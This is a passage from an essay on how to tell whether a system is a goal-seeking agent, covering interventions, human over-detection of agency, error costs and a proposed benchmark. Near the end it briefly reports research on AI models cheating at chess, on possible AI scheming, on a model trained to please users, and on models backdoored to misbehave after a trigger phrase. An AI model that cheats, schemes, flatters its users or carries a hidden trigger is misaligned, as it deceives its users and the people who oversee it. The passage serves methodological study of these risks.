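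An experimenter can prevent both mistakes by choosing at random when to change each mechanism, since a coin toss is unrelated to the season. Kenton and colleagues assume that such experiments are available, and leave discovering agents from observation alone to later work. For a government or an economy, observational records may be the only data available.

An intervention can also disturb more than the experimenter intended. Testing the integrating controller requires stopping its command from affecting the heat. Suppose a technician does this by switching off the heater at the wall, and the controller runs on the same circuit. The controller loses power, so its command stops responding to the outside warmth, and the algorithm counts it as an agent. In the data, the disabled controller looks the same as a mouse that stopped responding because it no longer had a reason to.

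The remedy is to check that the system can still respond to something. After cutting off the effects of the command, the technician could set a new target temperature and see whether the command changes. Telling a language model that its choices no longer matter might confuse it, so an experimenter should confirm that it can still do a similar task in which its choices matter.

### How people compare

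The usual alternative to a formal scan is human judgement, which is also known to err. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *A Study of Apparent Behavior*, filmed cardboard shapes moving around a rectangle with a section that opened like a door. Most viewers treated the shapes as living beings with intentions, for example by describing a collision as a fight. Only one viewer described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. According to the review *When shapes are more than shapes*, later researchers got similar results with other shapes, other plots and much shorter films.

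The viewers were not obviously wrong. Heider and Simmel used some of the same language themselves because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated, so the viewers had a good case by the prediction standard. By the adaptation test, they were wrong about the shapes, which would have moved the same way whatever happened, but not about the people who had arranged them.

Random patterns give clearer evidence of error. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* describes experiments in which shapes on random paths seemed to chase one another if they faced the right way. In another experiment, people led to expect letters or faces in pure noise reported seeing them over a third of the time.

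A popular explanation is that evolution made people oversensitive to agents. The reasoning, set out in *The Agential View of Misfortune*, is that an animal may lose a meal by fleeing from an imaginary predator but may lose its life by ignoring a real one. *Religion and Morality* calls the proposed result "hyperactive" agency-detection devices, which have also been used to explain belief in gods and spirits. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* argues that an oversensitive detector is probably the main reason some AI systems attract ethicists' attention.

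The direct evidence for such a device is weak. Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026), in *I see moving people*, showed 74 people short animations of moving dots. Half contained a walking figure made of 12 dots, and the other half contained the same dots scattered. Extra dots made the figure harder to see. If people have a built-in tendency to see agents when the evidence is unclear, they should have reported a figure more often as the extra dots increased. Instead they became more inclined to report that there was none.

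The researchers told some participants that 75% of the animations contained a walker and told the others 25%, when the true figure was 50% for both groups. The group told 75% said "yes" more readily, especially when the animations had the most extra dots. This supports a rival theory in which people see agents that aren't there when they expect agents and the evidence is poor. Belief in the supernatural did not by itself predict how readily people said "yes", although an earlier study had found more false alarms among believers in the paranormal.

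The experiment is a limited test of the evolutionary theory. Nothing bad happened to participants who missed a walker, so the results are weak evidence of how people would respond alone in a dark forest. Participants who thought that 75% of the animations contained a walker also had good reason to say "yes" when unsure, whatever they saw.

Researchers can have strong expectations too. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes how the psychologist Herbert Terrace tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. Terrace realised only after going through recordings of every session that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Summerfield and colleagues see similar risks in research on whether AI systems scheme. One study of models that cheat at chess counted some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, though they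 might just have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues recommend comparing behaviour with a realistic alternative explanation, since any system that makes random errors will sometimes fall short of perfect behaviour.

### What the errors cost

The argument about predators is sound as advice on what to do. If p is the probability that an agent is present, it is worth acting on the possibility when

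p × (cost of missing an agent) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

When missing an agent is much worse than a false alarm, it makes sense to act on a small chance that an agent is there, without believing that it is. For example, if missing a lion is 1,000 times as bad as running from the wind, a person should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 in 1,001, even while thinking that it is probably only the wind.

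For the scan in which one detection in five is right, p is 0.2 for each detection, and acting on it is worthwhile if a miss does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm. This is probably true for a system that controls a power station. The action could also take little effort at first. Instead of examining all 100 candidates closely, a safety team could examine the 19 that the scan flags and expect to find 3.8 of the five real decisions. The other 1.2 would need some other safeguard. A scan whose detections are usually wrong could therefore be a useful filter, provided that nobody treats its output as a finding.

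False positives can do harm. If most alarms are false, people will start to ignore them. An engineer who thinks a thermostat is resisting control may spend a day investigating its supposed motives and overlook a miswired heater. Summerfield and colleagues note that reports of AI scheming reach the press and policymakers quickly, often without the caveats in the original research. They ask for stricter methods because they take the risks seriously, and a run of exaggerated claims could make a true warning harder to believe.

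### A benchmark with known answers

Nobody can estimate the real error rates of these methods without a set of systems whose correct labels are known in advance. The most useful tests would be pairs of systems that behave alike until someone intervenes:

| Agent by the adaptation test | Matched non-agent |
|---|---|
| Trial-and-error controller | Integrating controller |
| Mouse that learns where the cheese is | Clockwork mouse wired to the dial that moves the cheese |
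| Baker who keeps the prices that earn most | Formula that raises prices in a shortage |
| Robot that is still learning | Frozen copy of the same robot |

A good benchmark would also need these features:

- Real agents should be rare, since a method that does well on an even mixture may do badly when only 5% of candidates are agents.
- Data should be limited and noisy, with some hidden common causes and some interventions that go wrong.
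- Several descriptions of each system should leave out different variables, so that researchers can see how often the verdict changes.
- Scores should count false agents, missed agents and wrong goals separately.
- Disputed cases such as natural selection should have a separate label for each standard of truth.
- The people running a method should not know the answers.

No published benchmark of this kind seems to exist. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* states that there is still no established method for attributing goals to such systems.

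For small programs, someone could build the benchmark now, because the code shows how each one adapts. Trained networks are much harder to label. Researchers can train a model to pursue a goal, but they then have to establish that it learned that goal and not something similar. Højmark and colleagues had this difficulty with the model they had trained to please users. Smith and colleagues give the example of models trained to misbehave only after a certain trigger phrase. Such a model might be hiding its intentions until the phrase appears, or it might have a simple reflex, and knowing how it was trained is not enough to tell which. Smith and colleagues expect deliberately trained models to be useful, but they also expect that determining what these models believe and want will be almost as hard as it is for ordinary ones.
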